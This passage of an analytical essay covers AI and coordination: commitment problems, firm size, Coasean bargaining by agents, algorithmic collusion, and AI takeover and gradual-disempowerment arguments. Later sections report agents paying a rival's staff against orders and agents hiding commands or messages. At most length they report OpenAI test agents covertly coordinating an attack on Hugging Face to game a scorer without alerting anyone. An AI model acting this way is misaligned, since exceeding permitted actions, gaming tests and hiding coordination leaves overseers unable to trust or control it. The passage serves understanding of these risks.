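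Dividing the territory works better. If A takes $18 trillion of it and B keeps $2 trillion, A has nothing to gain by attacking, because on average a war would leave it with $17 trillion. This peace can hold without a judge to enforce it, as long as the division doesn't make A much stronger. If the new land raises A's chance of winning a second war above 95 per cent, attacking for the rest becomes worthwhile. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such commitment problems are one of the main reasons why rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

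### Promises that others can check

AI might help people and countries make credible commitments. In *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco suggest that AI agents could bind themselves through cryptography or secure hardware. For example, a lender's agent might prove that it had deleted a customer's financial history after deciding on a loan. Agents could also let one another inspect their code and simulate how they would behave, which no human negotiator can offer. Obadia and Greco note that the cryptography is still impractical for many uses, while secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees.

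*Verification* could become less intrusive. Countries often refuse inspections because inspectors would learn more than a treaty requires. An AI inspector could read a country's confidential records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on (such as whether the country has more than 1,500 missiles) and delete what it had read. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector. The country could also keep some missiles out of its records, so somebody would still need to look for them.

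AI could make monitoring cheap enough to run all the time. A country that learns of a planned attack months before the attacker is ready has time to arm or find allies. The warning is much less useful to a country that has neither weapons nor allies.

*Neutral arbiters* would help most with small disputes. It isn't worth spending £1,000 on a lawyer to recover £200, so people avoid agreements that might lead to such a dispute. An AI arbiter that charged £2 would make those agreements worthwhile, and it could enforce its own rulings if both parties had paid a deposit into an account it controlled. It could not enforce a ruling on the territory in the example, because it could not stop an army.

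Wars can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Better AI forecasts might bring their estimates closer together, but each side has reason to hide the facts needed for an accurate forecast. For example, a country that reveals a flaw in its rival's air-defence software loses the advantage, because the rival will fix it. AI may also improve deception as fast as it improves people's ability to detect it.

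### The case for bigger organisations

AI workers might make promises unnecessary inside an organisation. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, begins by noting that many industries favour large firms. A firm that sells more can spread its fixed costs over more sales. A monopoly that makes engines and another that makes cars each add a profit margin, so merging them can make cars cheaper. But coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. If every pair of workers had to stay on good terms, ten workers would have 45 relationships to maintain and 1,000 would have 499,500.

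Wei Dai attributes most of these costs to people wanting different things. Employees hide mistakes, compete for promotion and work less when nobody is watching, so firms pay other people to check on them. If all the workers were AI systems that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost disappear and companies could grow much bigger. He applies the same reasoning to states. A country might nationalise everything productive and have it run by copies of one AI system that obeyed the country's leader, then outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

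Workers with identical aims can still have different information, so a thousand loyal agents may duplicate one another's work or misunderstand what their owner wants. An economy under a single owner would also have no rival firms whose success could show that it was doing something badly. Wei Dai's argument is therefore stronger for firms held back mainly by office politics than for firms that mainly struggle to find out what is happening.

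Friedrich Hayek thought this second problem ruled out central planning. He argued in 1945 that people on the spot have much of the knowledge an economy needs, such as a shipper who knows which lorries are about to travel half-empty, and that they cannot pass it all on in time. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reconsiders this argument for AI that can do all the mental work people do.

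They model a headquarters and several local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can specify how much effort a manager should put into learning her customers' tastes. She will make more effort if she owns the café, because she can then keep running it if she falls out with headquarters. But if headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α the share of its uncoordinated value that a manager could earn without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is better whenever

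λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. Headquarters must also be able to acquire the manager's knowledge. If it cannot, owning the café gives headquarters no extra reason to invest and gives the manager less reason to, so local ownership is better, as Hayek thought.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. If there are N cafés and it can deal with only K of them at once, central ownership is better whenever

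λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 12 if headquarters can deal with ten cafés, 2.4 if it can deal with 50 and 1.2 if it can deal with all 100. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn more local knowledge into data and to raise K, so they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

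### What shops and cookies show

The clearest examples come from retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. One of the company's founders said planning was no longer the shop manager's job. In 1987 Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

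Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. In other research they cite, firms that invested more in information technology grew more, mainly in sales rather than staff.

These changes fit the theory, but most of them happened before modern AI. Cheaper imports, better roads and weak enforcement of competition law could also have helped big chains, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue. They mention an early test of AI management, Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude made the key decisions for a small shop but failed to make a profit.

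They also list exceptions to their prediction. People still do better in some rare situations with little data, and at reading a customer's face or handling unfamiliar objects. A machine on Mars has to decide some things itself because instructions take minutes to arrive. Governments can block mergers, require companies to let customers move their data, or reserve certain decisions for human judges or doctors. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times.

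AI can also spread knowledge from large organisations to individuals. A café owner who can use AI to get the purchasing and accounting expertise of a large chain may no longer need to belong to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but think headquarters will keep its advantage where local decisions strongly affect one another. A chain's advantage should therefore last longer in deliveries, where one lorry serves many shops, than in hairdressing.

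### The drummer next door

Séb Krier thinks AI could instead let people directly settle matters they now leave to governments. Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and his neighbours could make a private deal that left them all better off. Such deals are rare because bargaining is expensive. As Obadia and Greco note, nobody will draft a contract over two pence of pollution, so towns either ban vehicles from a street or leave residents to breathe the fumes. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can bargain for them in a split second.

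Take a dispute about noise. Ben wants to play the drums on Saturday afternoon and would pay up to £30 to do so. His neighbour Ana works nights and would give up an afternoon's sleep for £20. If he pays her £25, each is £5 better off. But if arranging the deal costs them more than £10 in time and embarrassment, it isn't worth making. This is what their agents would have to do:

| Step | What the agents do | What could go wrong |
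|---|---|---|
| Finding | Ben's agent works out who can hear the drums and contacts their agents | Someone invents neighbours to claim extra payments |
| Learning preferences | Ana's agent knows that £20 is enough, except on the day before an exam | It misjudges her, or reveals her sleeping habits |
| Bargaining | They settle on £25 for playing from two to four, below an agreed volume | Each bluffs, and they miss a good deal |
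| Monitoring | A sensor on Ana's wall measures the volume without recording speech | Ben disputes the reading |
| Enforcing | Ben's deposit pays Ana extra if he plays until five | Ben plays without making a deal or paying a deposit |

Before they can bargain, somebody has to decide whether Ana has a right to quiet or Ben has a right to make noise. If Ana has the right, Ben pays her and plays. If Ben has it, he plays without paying, since Ana would not give him the £30 he would want for stopping. He plays either way, but Ana is £25 better off if the right is hers. Krier regards the decision about who has the right as a political choice that agents can't make for a society.

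Whether Olson's free-rider problem appears also depends on who holds the right at the start. Krier gives the example of 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and name a price for letting a factory pollute more. If the residents have a right to clean air, each only has to be counted to receive a share of the payment. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents have to raise money to stop it, and each would rather let the others pay.

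The last row of the table matters most for life without a ruler. If Ben ignores the whole system, Ana needs a court or the police. Krier accepts this and expects the state to enforce contracts, protect basic rights and stop people who would release a pathogen, since nobody can safely bargain with them. Under his proposal, people could need less government for everyday conflicts but would still rely on the state for protection.

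Krier also concedes that no outside authority can make rulers keep their promises. He hopes that public prices and automated audits would make rulers lose political support if they cheated. That might restrain a president who needs votes, but it would do little if the president no longer needed followers.

### Agents in ordinary markets

Personal agents may change ordinary buying and selling sooner than they settle disputes over noise. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect them to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper. An agent can compare thousands of flats or bargain with dozens of landlords at once, and it can start searching a year and a half early because its time costs so little. If a small firm could find and check suppliers this cheaply, it could buy services that only large firms can now organise for themselves.

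The savings may be smaller once everyone has an agent. When a customised job application takes an hour to write, an employer can assume that most applicants are interested. If agents send out thousands of applications, employers have more to sort and learn less from each one. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI systems for reading their pages. Such charges deliberately restore some of the friction that agents removed.

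### Holdouts, poor bargainers and disloyal agents

Bargains are harder to reach when many people have to agree. Suppose twelve neighbours can hear Ben's drums and each would accept £2 to put up with the noise. Ben would pay up to £30 and they need £24 in total, so a deal is possible. But if everyone has a veto and eleven neighbours ask for £2, the twelfth can demand £8. If two of them try this, the total rises to £36, which is more than Ben would pay, and the deal fails.

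Krier suggests that neighbours privately tell a shared program the least they would accept. The program then makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and pays every neighbour the same amount. He argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. This isn't quite right if the common payment is the highest figure anyone has named. A neighbour who says £2.40 instead of £2 raises the total to £28.80, which Ben will still pay, and every neighbour gains 40 pence.

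Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that vetoes make this problem worse in large groups. Faster bargaining does not remove the problem, because people still have a reason to hide what they would accept.

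Krier's stronger remedy is to tax people on the price they name. At a rate of 5 per cent, someone who claimed that a house was worth $10 million to block a development would owe $500,000 a year. He would also make a group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out as a result. These rules might work, but somebody would have to impose them on people who had not agreed, so the system would no longer be purely voluntary.

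Unequal wealth is a separate problem. If Ana can't pay her rent this week, she may give up sleep for £5 when she would normally want at least £20. Krier recognises that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute for the same reason. He proposes public funding for basic agents, much as some countries pay for defence lawyers. This could give Ana as skilled a negotiator as Ben has, but she would still be short of money for rent.

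Skill may also remain unequal. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on how much compute it uses. A company negotiating a £10 million contract can sensibly spend £10,000 on its agent, but a tenant disputing £200 cannot.

An agent may also serve the company that supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A shop's agent can have better information about the shop's products, but it can also steer customers towards whatever the shop wants to sell. Independent agents have less reason to do this, although a platform can slow them or shut them out.

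Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, because users can switch to better ones. But users don't see the better deals their agent passed over, so they may not know they should switch. If an agent makes purchases 2 per cent more expensive, someone who spends £20,000 a year loses £400, in amounts too small to notice. Independent testing would help users identify disloyal agents, and a right to take their stored preferences to a competitor would make switching easier.

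### Easier collusion

Tools that help tenants organise would also help landlords fix rents. If AI agents watch every sale, the members of a cartel can detect and match secret price cuts immediately. Cowen's worry about protection agencies therefore applies to ordinary firms too.

Software can keep prices high without any explicit agreement between sellers. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found signs of a similar effect among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins did not rise when only one adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter when both did. The researchers had to infer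 which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

More capable agents could also hide their agreements. Obadia and Greco list hiding messages in ordinary-looking text among agents' new abilities. They warn that teaching agents cryptography might help malicious people, or the agents themselves, to "collude and cartelise against humans".

Easier coordination might still help the public more than companies, because three large companies could already talk to one another while a million customers could not. But each company has more money at stake than each customer and needs fewer partners, so companies are likely to use the new tools first, as Olson's theory implies. Much would depend on whether regulators could inspect the agents' instructions and records. Competition law in many countries depends on proving an agreement, and there may be no agreement to prove if two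 algorithms have each learned not to undercut the other.

### Tests of mediation and negotiation

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published the best-known test of AI mediation. They called their system the "Habermas machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised the leading one, and the model revised it.

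More than 5,000 people took part in the research. Participants who compared the AI's statements with a human mediator's preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion. But participants only had to endorse a statement. Nobody had to give up money or land, or trust an opponent to keep a promise, so the experiment tested the bargaining part of coordination but not enforcement.

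Tests of AI agents that negotiate for people have had mixed results. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had agents act for buyers and sellers in simulated consumer deals. Some models got much better terms than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. A person with a weaker agent could therefore lose money to someone with a stronger one. In a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), participants wrote instructions for agents that then held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did well overall and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share, much like warm and dominant people. But some agents also used tricks that only work on machines, such as hiding commands in their messages.

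Larger markets seem harder for AI agents. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft built a simulated marketplace for agents and found that the best models could come close to the ideal result when the search system worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. Newer models may not share this weakness.

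ARIA plans a more demanding test in Britain. Its programme, on which it is spending nearly £50 million, includes a physical "Arena" where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. Rival teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. ARIA now expects to open the Arena in early 2027, rather than in the third quarter of 2026 as first planned. Because some participants will be trying to cheat, researchers should learn more about enforcement from this test than from the experiments so far.

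### Which costs will fall faster?

Coase's reasoning shows why cheaper coordination could produce either larger or smaller organisations. In the earlier example, a firm organised 500 tasks because each outside deal cost £50 and the cost of organising a task inside rose by 10 pence with every task. AI could change these numbers in several ways:

| What AI does | Cost of an outside deal (M) | Rise in internal cost per task (k) | Size of the firm |
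|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £50 | £0.10 | 500 tasks |
| Cuts outside costs by 90% | £5 | £0.10 | 50 tasks |
| Cuts internal costs by 90% | £50 | £0.01 | 5,000 tasks |
| Cuts both by 90% | £5 | £0.01 | 500 tasks |
| Cuts outside costs by 80% and internal costs by 90% | £10 | £0.01 | 1,000 tasks |

Even in the last row, where making a deal costs independent people a fifth of what it did before, the firm doubles in size. Krier may therefore be right that AI will make bargaining far easier, even if Wei Dai is also right that organisations will grow.

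Whether AI cuts the cost of coordination more within organisations than between strangers depends partly on whether agents obey their owners. An owner needs no contracts with agents that reliably follow instructions, but two strangers with equally obedient agents still have opposing interests, so each has to worry that the other will break the deal. Reliable obedience therefore cuts internal costs more than outside ones. If agents often misunderstand or ignore instructions, large organisations lose much of this advantage because they have to pay for supervision again.

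Where courts are honest and quick, or where deposits can cover everything at stake, strangers can rely on each other's promises, and the cost of dealing with outsiders can fall a long way. Under anarchy, AI may make it easy for rivals to find one another and draft an agreement, but without enforcement they may be unable to trust it. Merging or submitting to one owner then becomes more attractive, which is one reason weak government might lead to larger private organisations instead of a world of independent individuals.

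It also matters who controls how AI agents find and deal with each other. If open standards let any agent deal with any other, individuals and small firms can find partners cheaply. If they have to go through a few platforms, the platforms' owners can charge for access and keep much of what the agents save.

Finally, *somebody has to pay for the tools*. A company that buys coordination software keeps the savings, but a program that helps a million tenants organise benefits all of them, including those who did not pay for it. Olson's problem therefore affects the development of coordination tools as well as their use. Public money could provide some of the missing funding, as ARIA is trying to do by funding open-source tools, and subscriptions might pay for members-only features. Without such funding, the tools for large organisations will probably improve first.

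## When AI systems are parties themselves

Most arguments about AI and power are based on the assumption that AI serves whoever operates it. If it does, the balance of power depends on which people have the most and best agents. But if some systems pursue goals that no person wants them to pursue, they become parties to the contest too, and people might face a coalition made up entirely of AI systems.

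### Whose ends does the system serve?

An AI system adds to its owner's power when it makes the outcomes the owner wants more likely and changes course if the owner objects. It pursues its own goal when it keeps choosing actions that lead to some result, even though the owner would tell it to stop if they knew. This definition concerns behaviour, so it applies whether or not the system has feelings.

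The case is harder when an agent completes its owner's task by means the owner has forbidden. Suppose a construction company tells its agent to win a contract without contacting the rival bidder's staff. The agent pays one of them to reveal the rival's price, and the company wins. The company now has more power over its competitor but less over its own agent, which disobeyed it.

A company's AI agent might make a payment the company has banned in order to win a contract. The agent's reason hardly matters to the bidder who lost, but it bears on whether the agent was acting as a party itself. The agent may have misunderstood the ban. If it stops when a manager repeats the order, it was only serving the company carelessly. If it hides the payment and carries on, it is pursuing the contract as a goal of its own, even though the company gave it that goal. The goal may end with the task. An agent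 that kept the same goal from one task to the next, and resisted attempts to change it, would be much more like a rival faction.

### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems might be able to defeat humanity by numbers alone. Many other accounts involve a system far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would turn against people and asked only whether they could win.

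His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. On the estimates Karnofsky uses, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. If 300 million copies doubled every year, there would be 4.8 billion after four years.

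People could try to switch off the computers that AI systems run on. Karnofsky thinks that systems working together would avoid open conflict until they had computers that people could not reach or did not know about, perhaps with help from human allies. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government but rise up quickly once they see a chance of winning together. He also doubts that the AI systems of rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. If they all joined forces against people, only the total strength of each side would matter.

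The argument depends heavily on the copies acting together, and three hundred million copies working for rival owners would not be a coalition. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that Karnofsky leaves out international politics. Countries that saw a single dominant AI as a threat to their survival would compete fiercely for chips, raw materials and research long before 2036. This rivalry could make it harder for one population of agents to grow unchecked, but it would also give governments a reason to put agents in charge of weapons quickly. There would also be fewer copies than Karnofsky estimates if the best systems needed long computations for each answer, as many of them now do.

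### Trading or merging

Human coalitions spend much of their effort bargaining and making members keep their promises. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AI systems might avoid much of this. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves the transaction costs that Coase described, or merge, which makes it harder to keep employees working in the owners' interests. Two AI systems might avoid the drawback of merging by creating a third system that pursues the goals of both.

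Suppose one system values forests and another values solar power. Each controls 25 plots that suit trees and 25 that suit solar panels. A system gets 3 units of what it values from a suitable plot and 1 unit from an unsuitable one, so each gets 100 units on its own (25 × 3 + 25 × 1). Let U₁ and U₂ measure how well the two goals are met. A merged system that gives them equal weight maximises

U = ½U₁ + ½U₂

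The merged system plants trees on all 50 plots that suit them and puts panels on the other 50, so each goal scores 150 instead of 100. The two systems could have swapped plots instead, but each would then have had to guard its land against the other, which is unnecessary after a merger because only one system remains.

A merger could also have let countries A and B, in the earlier example, draw lots for their territory without fearing that the loser would attack. They would still have to trust each other while merging. Each would need to check that the new system had the agreed goals and that the other had not kept back weapons or a hidden copy of itself.

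Robin Hanson suggested that people could live among much more capable robots like pensioners in a foreign country. They would be safe if the robots used the same laws to protect human property as to keep peace among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai replies that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so people could not rely on those laws for protection. He also points out that a system that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that does not, which could put safe systems at a disadvantage.

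### Why the coalition might not form

The merged system in the example needs a formula for each goal, but real AI systems may not have one. Jonathan Paulson makes this objection in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) and adds that reading each other's code might not help AIs coordinate. He compares it to people trying to cooperate by reading each other's brain scans. Researchers would first have to get much better at working out what happens inside a model.

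Punishment may work less well on AI systems than on people. A person who breaks a promise has one body and can't easily hide from the police, whereas a program might copy itself to another country and return under a new name. Systems from different developers may also have conflicting goals and deceive one another, and one might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome when a single system ends up in control. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would share those values, and people might also find allies among the rest. But a long conflict between AI systems could kill people who had no part in it.

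This reasoning works best if the systems' values vary independently. If ten independent systems each have a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If all ten come from the same training method and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10 per cent. People would also need something to offer the other systems. In the earlier example of states with 120, 100, 75 and 5 units, the larger states could divide up the smallest because none of them needed it as an ally. People could be in the same position if AI systems controlled nearly all resources.

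Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several systems would survive at all. Let A be the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack, L the time by which its rival lags behind, and D the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

A < L + D

If the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. It does not survive if it is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare. The model leaves out the possibility that people detect and disable the attacker.

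### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents cooperated although the company had intended to keep them apart. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed that way.

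*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation, carried out for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covered about 1,300 transcripts. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the other agents. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

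Most of the agents were mainly hoping to find clues at Hugging Face about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The group had worked out within hours how to produce answers to the test, but these agents believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check the records, so the answers they already had would have been enough.

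Like the construction company's agent, these agents used methods that their instructions ruled out. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. The attack did not serve OpenAI either, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities and could learn nothing useful from a faked score. Passing the test had become a goal that the agents pursued against their operator's wishes.

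The agents divided up the work and developed rules for managing shared files and vetoing plans. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some of the coordination was poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Other agents complained that someone had overwritten their work.

Several agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice the free-riding that Olson's theory predicts. However, one agent abandoned a risky experiment after deciding that it might spoil its own score for too little benefit.

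About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one experimental model, and nearly all the rest were another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks, and one researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration with other agents. The incident is therefore strong evidence that similar agents can coordinate with little effort without merging or signing contracts, but much weaker evidence about agents from rival developers whose goals conflict.

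It also reveals little about lasting aims. Some agents passed their notes to others before their own runs ended, so the project outlasted individual agents, but its aim was still to pass a test. The agents' willingness to end their own runs is evidence against a strong drive to survive, though not against loyalty to the group. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the material.

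In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal impression that the incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, which later and more capable models could join. One reader suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. If so, the danger might end with the task, but Cotra expects future agents to have longer-term aims.

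### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose power without any AI system disobeying its operator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. That dependence adds to the influence of the choices people make as voters, customers and workers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't.

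Company directors might follow their AI advisers because competitors that do so make more money. A ministry might use AI to write more rules than any legislator could read. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment, and shape what people want. These changes can reinforce one another, as when companies that employ hardly anyone use their profits to lobby against regulation. They could eventually take control away from rulers and companies too, whereas the intelligence curse leaves both in charge.

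Suppose people direct 100 units of spending a year and AI systems direct 10. If people's spending stays the same while the AI systems' spending doubles every year, people's share falls from 91 per cent to 24 per cent after five years and to 1 per cent after ten. Producers then have less reason to make what people want, and the AI systems can outbid people for land and energy.

When the paper came out, Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its operator intended. He worried more about some people using AI to seize power from others. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had made a related argument in 2019, suggesting as a working assumption that people with AI that serves them can copy any strategy an independent AI would use to gain influence. In the example, people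 could invest as heavily as the AI systems do, so their spending would grow as fast and their share would stay at 91 per cent.

This is a good answer for people who own something to invest. Someone who had only his labour to sell would have to rely on his vote or on other people's generosity. Even owners could get a result none of them wanted. All the shareholders might prefer every company to wait before automating, but each shareholder's agent might correctly advise him to support rapid automation, because a company that waits will lose its customers. Loyal agents could warn them and negotiate a common limit, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

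Rich democracies spend a lot on pensioners, which is a partial counterexample to the idea that institutions neglect people whose work they don't need. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves, so this spending may not be a good guide to how institutions will treat people when hardly anyone's work is needed.

### Specialised minds in larger wholes

Even AI systems might not remain independent. In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better communication would make individual minds more specialised and join them into larger wholes. He calls the argument speculative, and it assumes that no single system has taken over and that AI minds can exchange knowledge directly, much faster than people can by talking.

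Millidge distinguishes working out a new answer from reusing an existing one. He pictures a civilisation's knowledge as a sphere, with solved problems inside and new ones at the surface. If the radius doubles, the surface becomes four times as large and the volume eight times as large, so there are twice as many stored answers for each new problem. Most minds would then spend their time finding and adapting existing answers, while a few specialists did the original thinking. A mind that could borrow any other skill would have little reason to be self-sufficient.

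Better communication also makes large organisations easier to run, as Coase's reasoning implies. Millidge thinks specialisation and growth could lead to the same result. A liver cell cannot live on its own, but the body it belongs to can. Similarly, thousands of tiny firms that coordinated almost perfectly might behave like one giant firm, even if each had a separate owner. Only the group as a whole could then act independently.

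The comparison with a body has limits. Cells cooperate largely because they have nearly the same genes, and even then some multiply out of control and cause cancer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were alike in much the same way, but people and rival AI systems are not. Two firms can also communicate perfectly and still disagree about the price.

Millidge considers what might keep minds separate. The minds might strongly prefer autonomy, though he expects competition and better coordination to overcome this preference. A balance like the one between species could also emerge, in which any type of mind that becomes too common gives others a reason to exploit its weaknesses. The speed of light would limit how large a closely coordinated mind could become.

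Belonging to a network could make a mind more productive but leave it with less bargaining power. A mind that depended on the network for most of its abilities could not credibly threaten to leave, unlike a farmer who grows his own food and can refuse a bad deal.
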